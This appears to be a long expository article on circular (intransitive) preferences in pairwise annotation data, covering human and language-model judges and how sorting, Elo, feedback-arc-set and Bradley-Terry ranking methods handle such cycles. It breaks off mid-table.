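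If a cycle is stable, collecting more answers to the same questions will not remove it. The project could instead ask the annotator to score each item separately on accuracy, clarity and tone, and add up the scores with fixed weights. The totals cannot form a cycle, but by setting the weights the project decides how much clarity counts relative to accuracy, which the annotator's choices had not settled.

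## How often do cycles appear in labelled data?

Tversky and his successors chose options that were likely to produce cycles. Labelling projects don't select items this way, and cycles can be very rare when trained people compare items on a clear criterion. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six Microsoft employees, all experienced in judging web pages, compare results from three search engines for 51 queries, with about twelve pages per query. The assessors had to choose the more relevant page in each pair, with no ties allowed. On average, over 99% of triples were transitive, and no assessor fell below 98%.

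Guessing would have made 75% of triples transitive, so 99% is a smaller improvement than it looks, but it is still close to the maximum. Twelve pages make 220 triples, of which at most 70 can be cyclic. If 1% of the triples are cyclic, that is about two, and the coefficient of consistency is about 0.97.

The procedure probably made cycles less likely. The assessors had written guidelines on what counted as relevant. They could mark a page as "Bad" if it was spam, had not loaded or was clearly irrelevant. This removed the page from later comparisons, so they did not have to choose between two useless pages. The winner of each comparison also stayed on the screen to be compared with the next page, so an assessor who overrated a page would tend to keep overrating it. Her answers would be wrong but would still fit a ranking.

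The assessors were much more consistent with themselves than with one another. When one assessor preferred a page, a second chose the other page about 21% of the time. Random errors alone can't easily explain this. Suppose two assessors share one true ranking of twelve equally spaced pages and make errors as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If 1% of each assessor's triples are cyclic, each gets about 6% of the pairs wrong, and they disagree on about 9%. The rest of the disagreement probably came from consistent differences between assessors, such as how they interpreted vague queries. One query was just "binghamton", which is both a city and a university.

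### Judging sounds that have no name

Contradictions were much more common in an experiment with unfamiliar material. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data*, played listeners twelve computer-generated sounds, all based on a recording of how a cellist's arm moved during one stroke of the bow. Some versions left out the changes in pitch or volume, some flattened the movement in space, and two were slower. Each of the 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs, chosen at random, and said which sound in each pair gave a stronger impression of human movement. Thirty-seven of them (80%) contradicted themselves at least once.

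This 80% is a share of people, while the 99% for web pages is a share of triples, so the two figures differ less than they seem to. An assessor whose triples are 99% transitive will average about two circular triads in a full set of twelve pages. Many such assessors would be counted as contradicting themselves by the standard used for the listeners.

With 30 random pairs out of 66, a listener completes about 20 of the 220 triples. If cyclic triples were scattered at random, a rate of roughly 8% would give 80% of listeners at least one. The true rate could be lower, because loops of four or more sounds also count as contradictions, and with most pairs missing, such a loop may not contain a complete triple. It could also be higher, because one wrong answer often creates several cyclic triples, which concentrates them in fewer listeners. Even so, the listeners were clearly less consistent than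 the web assessors.

Crispino and colleagues suggest that listeners discover their rankings only gradually, as they hear more pairs, and find it increasingly hard to remember how they ordered the earlier ones. The listeners could not go back and change an answer. They also had no common vocabulary for the sounds, whereas most people can say why one web page answers a query better than another.

Translations seem to fall between web pages and sounds in how often cycles appear. In *A Graph-based Strategy to Streamline Translation Quality Assessments*, Pighin, Formiga and Màrquez found cycles in 9.7% of sets of six translations, although the annotator compared only about six of the fifteen possible pairs in each set.

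### Cycles as a test of the annotator

If careful judges produce few cycles, a project could use cycles to identify careless judges. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes this as a substitute for test-retest agreement, which measures how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. Retesting takes time and money, and annotators may be more tired or less careful the second time. A project can count circular triads in the first round of answers, provided that each annotator has judged all three pairs in some triples.

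The proposed score corrects for guessing in the same way as the kappa statistics that researchers use for agreement between annotators:

K = (share of transitive triples − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

With forced choices, the share of transitive triples expected by chance is 0.75, so an annotator with 99% transitive triples scores 0.96, and one with 80% scores only 0.20. If the annotator may also declare a tie, each triple has 27 possible sets of answers instead of eight. Thirteen of these are transitive, so the share expected by chance falls to 0.48. Amidei prefers the version with ties because the share expected by chance with forced choices is so close to the maximum of 1.

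The score also requires a fixed criterion, because even a careful annotator can produce cycles if their criterion changes. Amidei therefore considers the method less suitable for broad criteria such as "overall quality", which chatbot developers often ask annotators to judge.

### How consistent people produce a circular majority

So far each set of answers has come from one person, but most large datasets pool many people's answers. Pooling can create the circular majorities that Condorcet described, even if nobody's own answers form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three summaries. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator judges every pair according to their ranking, and the project keeps the majority answer for each pair.

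| Pair | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the pooled labels form a circular triad even though each annotator has a perfect coefficient of consistency. No annotator has made a mistake, so screening for careless annotators would not remove the cycle.

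Collecting more labels from similar people doesn't help either. With 300 annotators, 100 for each ranking, the vote on every pair is 200 to 100, a margin far too large for chance to explain the cycle. If the project instead sends each pair to one randomly chosen annotator, the three answers form a cycle only a third of the time, the same rate as for the annotator who switched at random between accuracy, clarity and tone.

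If three annotators each hold one of the six possible rankings at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if the second annotator holds one of the two rotations of the first annotator's order and the third holds the other, which leaves 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 combinations, or 5.6%. With very many annotators, the probability rises to about 8.8%. Real annotators usually agree more than they would at random because some answers are better than others, so cycles should be rarer.

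The experiment with sounds shows how the pattern can arise. Crispino and colleagues sorted their listeners into three groups of similar size and estimated a typical ranking for each. The first group disliked changes in pitch and volume, the second liked those changes but preferred calm movement, and the third valued rich movement above all. The original sound, with every feature at full strength, came last in the first group's ranking and first in the third's.

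Among the twelve sounds were one without changes in volume, one without changes in pitch, and one that played 50% slower. The groups' typical rankings put these three sounds in the following orders:

| Group | Share of listeners | Order of the three sounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | steady volume, steady pitch, slowed |
| Second | 33% | slowed, steady volume, steady pitch |
| Third | 37% | steady pitch, slowed, steady volume |

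These are Condorcet's three rankings. If all listeners followed their group's typical order, majorities of about two thirds would prefer steady volume to steady pitch, steady pitch to the slowed sound, and the slowed sound to steady volume. The listeners' actual votes may not form this cycle, because people within each group differed considerably and the rankings are only estimates. Still, ordinary listeners could produce such a cycle just by listening for different qualities.

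### A crowd judges search results

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, measured how often pooled answers are transitive. They took twelve queries from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines, and twelve documents for each query. They chose four documents from each of three grades that trained TREC judges had already assigned: highly relevant, relevant and not relevant. Each query had 66 pairs and 220 triples of documents, making 2,640 triples in all.

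The workers came from CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small tasks. They first had to pass a quiz, and the site dropped anyone whose accuracy on hidden test questions fell below 70%. At least three workers judged each pair. In one version of the task, workers had to choose the more relevant document, and in the other they could also call the two equivalent. Hui and Berberich kept the most common answer for each pair and settled split votes by giving more weight to workers with better scores on the test questions. Few workers judged all three pairs in any triple, so transitivity depended mainly on whether different people agreed.

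With forced choices, 96% of triples were transitive overall, with at least 91% for every query and 100% for one. With ties allowed, 75% were transitive overall, and the lowest figure for any query was 60%.

The 96% leaves 97 circular triads among the 2,640 triples. Condorcet's effect could have produced them, but ordinary disagreement is enough to explain them. The workers' agreement on forced choices (a kappa of 0.50) means that two workers gave the same answer about three quarters of the time. If all the workers had the same ranking in mind and every pair were equally hard, each worker would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority of three about 6% of the time. That would make about 5.5% of triples cyclic, somewhat more than the observed 3.7%. If errors were concentrated on close pairs, there would be fewer cycles, which could account for the difference. The researchers would have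 needed many more than three votes on each pair in the loop to establish a true circular majority.

### Why "equally good" is the answer that fails

The drop to 75% looks as if ties had made the workers much less consistent. Most of it comes from one kind of triple:

| Ties in the triple | Number of triples | Transitive | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 566 | 98% | 75% |
| One | 1,296 | 90% | 50% |
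| Two or three | 778 | 32% | 14% |

The last column assumes that a guesser picks each of the three answers equally often. The preferences that workers expressed were very consistent with each other. Allowing ties cut the number of circular triads in the strict sense from 97 to 11, presumably because workers chose a tie for the close pairs that they would otherwise have had to guess.

Most of the failures are in the last row. In a ranking with ties, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. A triple with exactly two ties always breaks this rule, because its third answer is a preference. The 32% that passed must therefore be the triples in which all three pairs were tied. The other 530 triples have exactly two ties and make up almost four fifths of all the failures in the version with ties.

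People call two items "equally good" when they see no difference worth mentioning, even if the items aren't exactly equal. As in Luce's semiorders, two differences too small to mention can add up to one that people notice. Someone can therefore reasonably rate A and B as equally good, B and C as equally good, and A as better than C.

The workers' ties were far from those of a ranking, in which two documents that tie with a third also tie with each other. If the workers had called two documents equivalent exactly when they shared one of the three TREC grades, each query would have had 18 ties and no triple with exactly two ties. The pooled answers contained about 26 ties per query, and about 44 triples with exactly two.

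Other uses of the tie button may have added to the problem. Two documents can seem equivalent because both are useless, because they suit different readings of the query, or because the worker is tired of comparing them. Workers also differ in how large a difference they ignore, so a tie may win the vote on one pair but not on another that is just as close. The kappa for agreement between workers was 0.25 with ties and 0.50 without them.

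Amidei suggests another explanation: forced choices look better partly because they are more often transitive by chance. Applying his proposed correction to both figures gives 0.85 for forced choices and 0.51 when ties are allowed. The gap remains large, so chance explains only part of it.

Treating a tie as "no noticeable difference" explains much more, because a triple with two ties and one preference is then no contradiction. The remaining contradictions are the 11 circular triads and the 127 triples in which workers called A and B equivalent but ranked a third document below one and above the other. Together these make up 5.2% of all triples, not far from the 3.7% found with forced choices. A project can therefore let annotators declare ties without making their preferences less coherent, but it should not deduce new ties from the ones they declare.

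### Several orderings in one pool

If pooled votes come from people with different rankings, it may be possible to recover those rankings from the votes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Each ordering k has its own set of scores and a weight π(k). For every comparison, the model draws an ordering according to the weights. It then has some probability, specific to that ordering, of choosing by coin flip, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule with that ordering's scores. This is the same idea as the mixture of rankings that Regenwetter and colleagues used for one person's choices between gambles, except that here a choice can also go against the drawn ordering.

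Most of the study is about language models. Chawla and colleagues asked seven of them to compare items within four sets of fifty: jokes, potential victims of a car accident, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The answers contained contradictions that no single set of scores could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording of the question and the order of the two items fixed. One model, asked whom to sacrifice, chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In most cases, the mixture predicted the answers to unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did.

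Some of these contradictions are not cycles. The test used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 80% fails this test, although their majority choices rank the items x, y, z. A mixture also doesn't explain every failure. A single ordering was the best fit to the answers one model, Gemma 4 31B, gave to the accident dilemmas, but those answers still contained more violations than a single ordering should produce.

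An extra ordering does not necessarily represent a different set of values, either. Some models also needed several orderings for city populations, which have only one correct order. One model put Denver third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the most common one, so the mixture reflected a persistent confusion about Denver.

The study's human evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decided whom a driverless car should hit when it could not avoid everyone. Chawla and colleagues estimate that the votes reflect three orderings of whom to spare. The largest, with a weight of 59%, tends to place children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, tends to place law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. The third has a weight of 15%.

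These weights are shares of comparisons pooled from many people. The model draws a new ordering for each comparison without using voters' identities. The pooled votes would look the same whether 59% of people always followed the first ordering or everyone followed it 59% of the time. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the pooled votes contain conflicting views, but it cannot show whether any individual's preferences form a cycle.

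The weights also make circular majorities less likely than the word "conflicting" suggests. If the supporters of an ordering with 59% of the votes always follow it, the majority answers reproduce that ordering, so they contain no cycle. Cycles can arise only where its supporters are divided, mainly over victims they consider almost equally deserving of protection. On those pairs, the other 41% can tip the vote. A minority of this size is much more likely to cause cycles when each pair receives a single vote, because a quarter or more of the answers then come from people who would order the items differently.

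### AI judges as a comparison

Researchers have more often counted cycles in the judgments of AI models, which can compare every pair without fatigue, than in those of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

These rates are not directly comparable with the human ones. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise the third answer cannot complete a cycle. If they left untestable triples out of the total, as this suggests, random answers would produce a cycle half the time instead of a quarter. For a judge who is usually consistent, only about a third of all triples form such a chain, so the three rates would correspond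 to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. The best of the three models would then fall between the trained web assessors and the crowd workers, although long answers are harder to compare than web pages.

Pokharel and colleagues found similar rates for their three small models, with about 1.8% to 5.2% of triples cyclic. They also ran each model twice on different random selections of pairs and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs on all four, even though Qwen produced the most cycles on three of them.

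The contrast is clearest for the 698 families seeking housing:

| Model | Coefficient of consistency | Kendall's tau between runs | Pairs whose order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.88 | 5.8% |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.93 | 3.5% |

On two other datasets, young people seeking housing and emergency patients, Qwen led the next model by only about 0.001, too little to call it more stable. But Llama's advantage in cycles did not make its rankings clearly more stable on any dataset, so one measure cannot substitute for the other.

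A ranking can be stable despite many cycles because it combines many answers about each item. With 698 families and 40% of the pairs compared, each family is in about 279 comparisons. If a model's contradictions are mostly small, they largely cancel out in each family's total. Conversely, a judge with few cycles can follow different coherent orders at different times. The same could happen with a person, so counting cycles cannot fully replace retesting annotators, although Amidei hoped it might.

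### The missing count for chatbot answers

None of these studies counts how often the same annotator produces a cycle when comparing chatbots' answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but Jahan and colleagues report violation rates only for the AI judges. A rate for most of the human labels would not be meaningful. At least 95% come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received a higher score. These labels can never form a cycle, even if voters were inconsistent, because if A has a higher score than B and B a higher score than C, then C cannot have a higher score than A.

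Another part of the dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see two models' answers and vote for the better one. A visitor who sees only two answers to her question cannot complete a triple. The votes of many visitors can still form a cycle between models, for example if model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. But each vote may be about a different question, so we cannot tell from such a cycle whether any one visitor would contradict herself.

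The other human results give only a rough idea of how often cycles appear when people compare chatbots' answers. Trained assessors with written guidelines produced cycles in about 1% of triples, while listeners with an unfamiliar task may have produced them in about 8%. People who compare chatbots' answers usually understand what they are reading, which should reduce cycles. But "better" is a much looser criterion than relevance to a query, so they may weigh accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

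Measuring the rate would not be expensive. A project could take 500 prompts with three answers each and have the same annotator judge all three pairs for a given prompt, which makes 1,500 comparisons in total. Mixing the pairs with other work would make annotators less likely to remember their earlier choices. If 5% of the triples were cyclic, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, precise enough to tell whether the annotators' rate is closer to that of the web assessors or that of the listeners.

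## What does ranking software do when it meets a cycle?

Most ranking software prints a single ranking even if an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. How it orders the three items often depends on something she never thinks about, such as the order in which someone listed them in the input.

### Sorting skips the question that would reveal the cycle

Many ranking tools use the sorting methods that programmers use for numbers, but ask the user which of two items she prefers whenever the method needs a comparison. The program infers whatever follows from earlier answers, so it asks fewer questions. Gwern's *Resorting Media Ratings* gives an extreme example. Suppose a program has two sorted lists of 1,000 items each, and the user prefers the lowest item on the first list to the highest item on the second. The program then infers that every item on the first list is better than every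 item on the second, so one answer settles a million pairs.

Insertion sort is one of the simplest of these methods. It takes the items in the order in which they are listed, and compares each new item with the lowest one already placed. The new item moves up past every item it beats and stops below the first one that beats it. With the circular answers, this happens:

| Starting list | Answers the program receives | Result | Question it never asks |
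|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C | A, B, C | A or C? |
| B, C, A | B over C, C over A | B, C, A | A or B? |
| C, A, B | C over A, A over B | C, A, B | B or C? |

Each list comes back unchanged after two questions, so the user may well conclude that her starting order was right. The other three starting lists also lead to one of these rankings after two questions. Once the program has put the first two items in order, the lower one always beats the third in the loop, so the program leaves the third item at the bottom and doesn't compare it with the top one.

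With more items, the starting list can cause larger errors. The annotator who wrongly put E over A had the true order A, B, C, D, E in mind. If the starting list is A, B, C, D, E, insertion sort compares only neighbours and returns the true order after four comparisons. If the list is E, A, B, C, D, it also makes four comparisons, but one is between E and A, which she gets wrong. It again returns the list unchanged, now with the worst item at the top. She would have put B, C and D above E, but the program never compares them with E.

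Quicksort and merge sort, two other common methods, also fail to detect cycles. All three methods skip comparisons whose results can be inferred from earlier answers, so the collected answers always fit the final ranking, however careless the annotator was. To find circular triads, a project also has to collect some of the skipped comparisons, preferably between items far apart in the list, since the sort has already compared all the neighbours.

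Sorting can hide a cycle even when people have compared every pair. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had 15 annotators compare images that 13 AI systems had made from the same long description. An image won a pair if it had a clear enough lead in the votes, and three experts settled the remaining pairs. The researchers then ranked the images from these 78 results per description, using a method inspired by merge sort. A standard merge sort of 13 items uses at most 37 comparisons, so it would leave at least 41 results unused and miss any cycle that depends on one of them. Wang and colleagues do not say what they did about cycles.

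### Quicksort and its pivot

Quicksort picks one item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. Items that beat the pivot go above it, items that lose go below it, and the program then sorts each of the two groups in the same way. In a circular triad, one item beats the pivot and the other loses to it, so the pivot always ends up in the middle:

- With A as the pivot, the ranking is C, A, B.
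- With B as the pivot, it is A, B, C.
- With C as the pivot, it is B, C, A.

In a three-item cycle, quicksort never compares the two items that are not the pivot. The ranking therefore depends on the order of the list if the program always uses the first item as its pivot, or on chance if it picks the pivot at random. As *Just Sort It!* (2015) points out in an analysis of quicksort with unreliable answers, the method also compares each pair at most once, so it never gets a second answer that might reveal a mistake.

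Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that quicksort with random pivots produces a ranking that contradicts, on average, at most three times as many answers as the best possible ranking (*Apply Sorting Algorithms to FAST Problem* (2019) summarises this and related results). The proof counts circular triads. Quicksort overrules an answer about two items only if they belong to a circular triad whose third item becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. Each item of the triad is equally likely to be that pivot, so each of the triad's three answers is equally likely to be the one overruled. The best ranking also has to overrule at least one of the three. Adding up over all triads, with an allowance for answers that belong to several, gives the factor of three.

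In the example with five items and one wrong answer, the best ranking contradicts one answer. Quicksort returns this ranking if the first pivot is B, C or D. If the first pivot is A, it puts E first, and if the first pivot is E, it puts A last. Both rankings contradict three answers, so the average number of contradicted answers over the five possible first pivots is 1.8.

This guarantee concerns agreement with the annotator's answers, including her mistakes, but most projects care about the true order. Ailon and Mohri show in *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) that, whatever the true order is, quicksort gets at most twice as many pairs wrong, on average, as the annotator would if she answered every question. In the example, she gets one pair wrong and quicksort gets 1.6 wrong on average. The best guarantee for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is also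 a factor of two, although that ranking needs every answer and a much harder calculation. With consistent answers, quicksort needs about 24 questions on average for ten items instead of 45, and about 650 for a hundred items instead of 4,950. Sorting is therefore a reasonable choice for a project on a small budget, as long as nobody takes the absence of cycles in its record as evidence that the annotator was consistent.

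### Counting wins

A program that has a result for every pair can rank the items by their number of wins. In a circular triad each item has one win, so the program needs another rule to break the tie. Many programs leave tied items in their input order, and others sort them alphabetically or randomly. Sports leagues often separate tied teams by their head-to-head results, but this doesn't work for three items in a loop.

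Ranking by wins handles the single wrong answer among five items better than sorting does. A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Even if the program breaks both ties the wrong way, it prints B, A, C, E, D, which has two pairs in the wrong order, while an unlucky sort has four. More generally, Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by Weighted Number of Wins Gives a Good Ranking*, prove that ranking by wins contradicts at most five times as many results as the best ranking, however the program breaks ties. They also show that their analysis cannot give a smaller factor.

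Counting wins works less well if some items face harder opponents than others. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives an example without a cycle. A beats B three times, C once and D twice. B beats C once and D once, and C beats D twice. All these results fit the ranking A, B, C, D. But B has won two of its five comparisons and C two of its four, so a program that ranks by win rate puts C above B, because B met A three times and C met A only once.

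### Elo ratings depend on the sequence

Elo ratings, which originated in chess, adjust for the strength of the opponent. Each item starts with the same rating, say 1500. Before each comparison, the program calculates the item's expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

The winner then gains K × (1 − its expected score), and the loser drops by the same amount. K is a constant, often 32. Beating a stronger opponent therefore earns more points than beating a weaker one. With the three circular answers, the ratings change as follows:

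| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

The final ranking is C, B, A. It contradicts two of the three answers, so it is worse than any ranking the sorting programs produced. With every other sequence of these three results, the winner of the last comparison also comes first and the ranking also contradicts two answers. C comes first here only because it won the last comparison, and won it against the item with the highest rating at the time.

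The order means little, because C is only 2.3 points ahead of A, which corresponds to a 50.3% chance of C winning. A reader who sees only first, second and third place cannot know this. A project can avoid the problem by averaging the ratings over many random sequences of the same results, or by fitting scores to all the results at once, since either method gives A, B and C equal scores.

### Overruling as little as possible

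A more principled approach is to look for the ranking that overrules the least evidence. Suppose ten annotators judge each pair. A beats B by 9 votes to 1, B beats C by 8 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 4. A program can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing A over B overrules a margin of 8 votes, reversing B over C a margin of 6, and reversing C over A a margin of only 2. The program therefore reverses C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

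The minimum feedback arc set is the set of answers with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every cycle. In this example it contains only C over A. A program can check every possible ranking of three items, but ten items have 3.6 million rankings and 25 items have more than 10²⁵. The problem is NP-hard even if every pair has an answer, so no known method is fast in every case. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) reports that a standard exact method took 0.44 seconds in tests with 18 items. Its running time slightly more than doubles with each additional item, so 40 items would take about seven weeks.

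Real data are often much easier to rank. Lopez used a program that builds the ranking from the top down, always extending the partial ranking with the lowest penalty so far. If the data contain few cycles, it finishes quickly without examining most of the alternatives. Maas and colleagues point out that if items linked by cycles are grouped together, no cycle spans two groups, and all majorities between any two groups favour the same group. A program can therefore rank each group separately and then put the groups in order.

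### Twenty-five rankings of translation systems

Lopez ran his program on 25 rankings of machine translation systems from the 2010 and 2011 editions of an annual workshop. It solved all of them in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. Only nine had no cycles. Eight of those nine compared two to eight systems each, including two that compared only two systems and so could not contain a cycle. The other 17 of the 25 rankings compared 8 to 25 systems each, and only one of them had no cycle.

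The workshop had ranked the systems by a simple score, and Lopez compared the optimal rankings with this score and two proposed variants. He gave each majority preference a weight equal to its margin, and added up the weights that each method overruled:

| Method | Total weight overruled |
|---|---|
| Minimum feedback arc set | 396 |
| Share of comparisons won, leaving out ties | 979 |
| Share of comparisons won or tied (the official score) | 1,140 |
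| Share of comparisons won, counting ties as failures to win | 1,215 |

The optimal rankings have the lowest total because they are chosen to minimise it, so the table does not prove that they are closer to the systems' true quality. It does show that even the best scoring rule overruled almost two and a half times as much evidence as necessary. Some of this was unrelated to cycles. In the one larger task without a cycle, the official score ranked a system from Prague third although it had beaten each of the nine others.

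The hardest case was French to English in 2010, with about two dozen systems. Even the best ranking contradicted 24 pairwise preferences, whose margins totalled 61 votes. Eleven of those preferences had a margin of one vote, and none had a margin of more than six. The task had nearly 8,300 judgements, or about 28 per pair, and a margin of five or six in 28 is ordinary when two systems are equally good. Most of these cycles could therefore come from chance differences between systems too close to separate. Lopez concluded that there was "no sensible way to put these systems into a total order", and this holds even if the cycles are accidental, because the data still don't support a total order.

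These contradictions arose only when the workshop's organisers combined many screens, which contained different sentences and sets of systems and came from different annotators. On each screen, an annotator saw a sentence with up to five translations and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of five yields ten pairwise preferences, which cannot form a cycle. But one system may translate short sentences best and another long ones, so the majorities across screens can be circular even if every annotator is consistent.

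Cycles also seem to be common when close competitors are compared on only a few questions. Liu and colleagues used a language model's scores, not human judgments, to compare each pair in groups of seven chatbots of similar ability on five questions. The majority results contained a circular triad in 35% of 3,600 such cases.

### How much should a large margin count?

Some methods, such as the one the statistician Patrick Slater proposed in 1961, ignore margins and look for the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences. Maas and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a judge who compares each pair of four items, W, X, Y and Z, three times. She chooses X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z and Z over W every time, but she chooses W over X and W over Y only twice out of three. Slater's method returns W, X, Y, Z because this reverses only one preference, Z over W, even though she made that choice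 every time. The ranking X, Y, Z, W reverses two preferences, W over X and W over Y, but she had contradicted each of those once.

To test how often ignoring the margins changes the ranking, Liu and colleagues generated random sets of preferences of varying strength, including circular ones. They compared the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences with the most likely ranking. The two differed in 14.7% of cases with four items and in 63.6% of cases with 32 items. Real preferences may be distributed differently, but ignoring the margins becomes riskier as the number of items grows.

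The voting method Ranked Pairs starts with the largest margin and works down, accepting each preference unless it would complete a loop with those already accepted. The preference it rejects is therefore the one with the smallest margin in that loop. *$p$-orderings* (2025) places these methods in one family, running from Slater's through the minimum total margin to Ranked Pairs. In effect, the family raises every margin to a power p before adding them up. If p is 0, all preferences count equally, and if p is 1, they count by their margins. If p is large enough, a single large margin outweighs any number of smaller ones.

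This priority for large margins can also lead to odd results. Maas and colleagues use a similar method and discuss a case that one of their referees constructed. A judge compares each pair of 101 items eleven times and ranks 100 of them the same way every time. She prefers the remaining item, W, to the best of the 100 by 7 choices to 4, but she prefers each of the other 99 to W by 6 to 5. The method accepts the 7 to 4 preference before the 6 to 5 ones, so it puts W at the top and overrules 99 narrow preferences. Putting W at the bottom would overrule only one preference. Maas and colleagues agree that the second ranking is more plausible, but they keep the simpler rule because they expect such cases to be rare.

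Unlike most ranking software, their method never reverses a preference that the judge expressed every time, and if such preferences form a cycle, it stops and advises the user to reconsider the data. They tried it with their cancer patients, who were choosing between radiotherapy and surgery. The patients compared possible outcomes that traded life expectancy against quality of speech. Of the eight who completed the task, five gave answers without cycles and one gave too many circular triads to be usable. The method produced a ranking for each of the other two by reversing four preferences. For one of these two patients, a loop connected all twelve outcomes.

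### Programs that leave the order open

A program can also decline to choose. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHEEMS* when they built CheemsBench, a test of how well reward models match human preferences in Chinese. For each prompt, they collected five responses and created five tasks, each comparing three neighbouring responses. The sets of three wrap round the list, so every pair appears in at least one task. Different annotators did the tasks, so their combined answers can form loops even though a single ranking of three cannot.

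The program draws an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat, and arrows in both directions for a tie. It then merges all the responses in a loop into one group, assuming they are of similar quality. It repeats this until no loops remain, then orders the groups. The basic cycle becomes a three-way tie, regardless of the list or the sequence of answers. Reward models then have to predict only the preferences between groups, so they are not penalized on pairs about which the annotators contradicted one another. The benchmark contains 17,600 ordered pairs, about 71% of the pairs that its 2,492 prompts could have supplied.

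However, merging can discard a lot of good information. In the example with five items and one wrong answer, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A. This loop includes every item, so the program would merge all five into one group and report no order, although nine of the ten answers were right. Ties can cause the same problem. If annotators call A and B equal, and B and C equal, the program treats A and C as equal too, even if someone judged A better than C.

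Wen and colleagues report that human annotations in this project had a conflict rate of 20.0% for prompts from public datasets and 21.6% for prompts from real users. GPT-4o's rates were 25.9% and 31.7%. They may be higher partly because GPT-4o judged separate pairs in the project's training data, whereas people ranked three responses at a time.

Statisticians have also built models that keep the cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that if the chances of winning are circular, no division of the items into ordered groups agrees with all the preferences. Even a three-way tie contradicts the annotator's choice of A over B. The model therefore estimates the circular pattern along with the overall scores, which makes it better suited to predicting the next comparison than to publishing a ranking.

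### Treating contradictions as noise

Some tools for personal use instead treat a contradictory answer as an ordinary mistake. Gwern wrote one of them, Resorter, for people who have given most of their films or books similar ratings and want to spread them out. The user compares pairs until she decides to stop. The program fits a Bradley-Terry model to all her answers and counts a tie as half a win for each item. A single answer can shift the scores but cannot determine the order of a million pairs by itself.

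By default, Resorter asks about as many questions as quicksort, 24 for ten items. Gwern notes that allowing for errors raises the number of questions a good method needs only by a constant factor, which depends on the error rate. Resorter also adds an invented comparison between each item and the next one on the starting list. The item with the higher old rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. This saves questions if the old ratings are good, but it gives the old ratings some influence on the result.

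Resorter mostly chooses questions about items with a large standard error, a measure of how uncertain each score is. In Gwern's example of ranking 23 anime series and films, the scores range from about −21 to 23 after three answers, but most standard errors are around 18,000. The program still prints a complete set of new ratings after ten questions. Gwern acknowledges that the program has no principled measure of uncertainty, so the user cannot know when to stop.

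*Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) describes a program that tries to fix this. It uses a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. The program starts with a range of plausible scores for each item and narrows the range with each answer. It can then draw many sets of scores that fit the answers and report how often each item comes first. On Niederman's laptop, one draw takes a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and around 50 milliseconds with 200, so the method is practical for short lists but not for many hundreds of items.

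If the program treats all items alike at the start, each has a one in three chance of being the best after the three circular answers. This is more useful than any of the rankings above, because it shows the user that her answers have not separated the items. But neither tool can represent a stable cycle. If she gave the same three answers a hundred times, both would rate A, B and C as almost equal and model her choices as nearly random, even though they were perfectly predictable.

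### When the answers support one ranking

Whether a program has good grounds for breaking a cycle in a particular place depends on the evidence for each link. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, all six rankings are equally likely at the outset, and she gets each question wrong 20% of the time. We can then calculate how probable each ranking is after she has answered:

| Answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Most likely ranking | Probability |
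|---|---|---|
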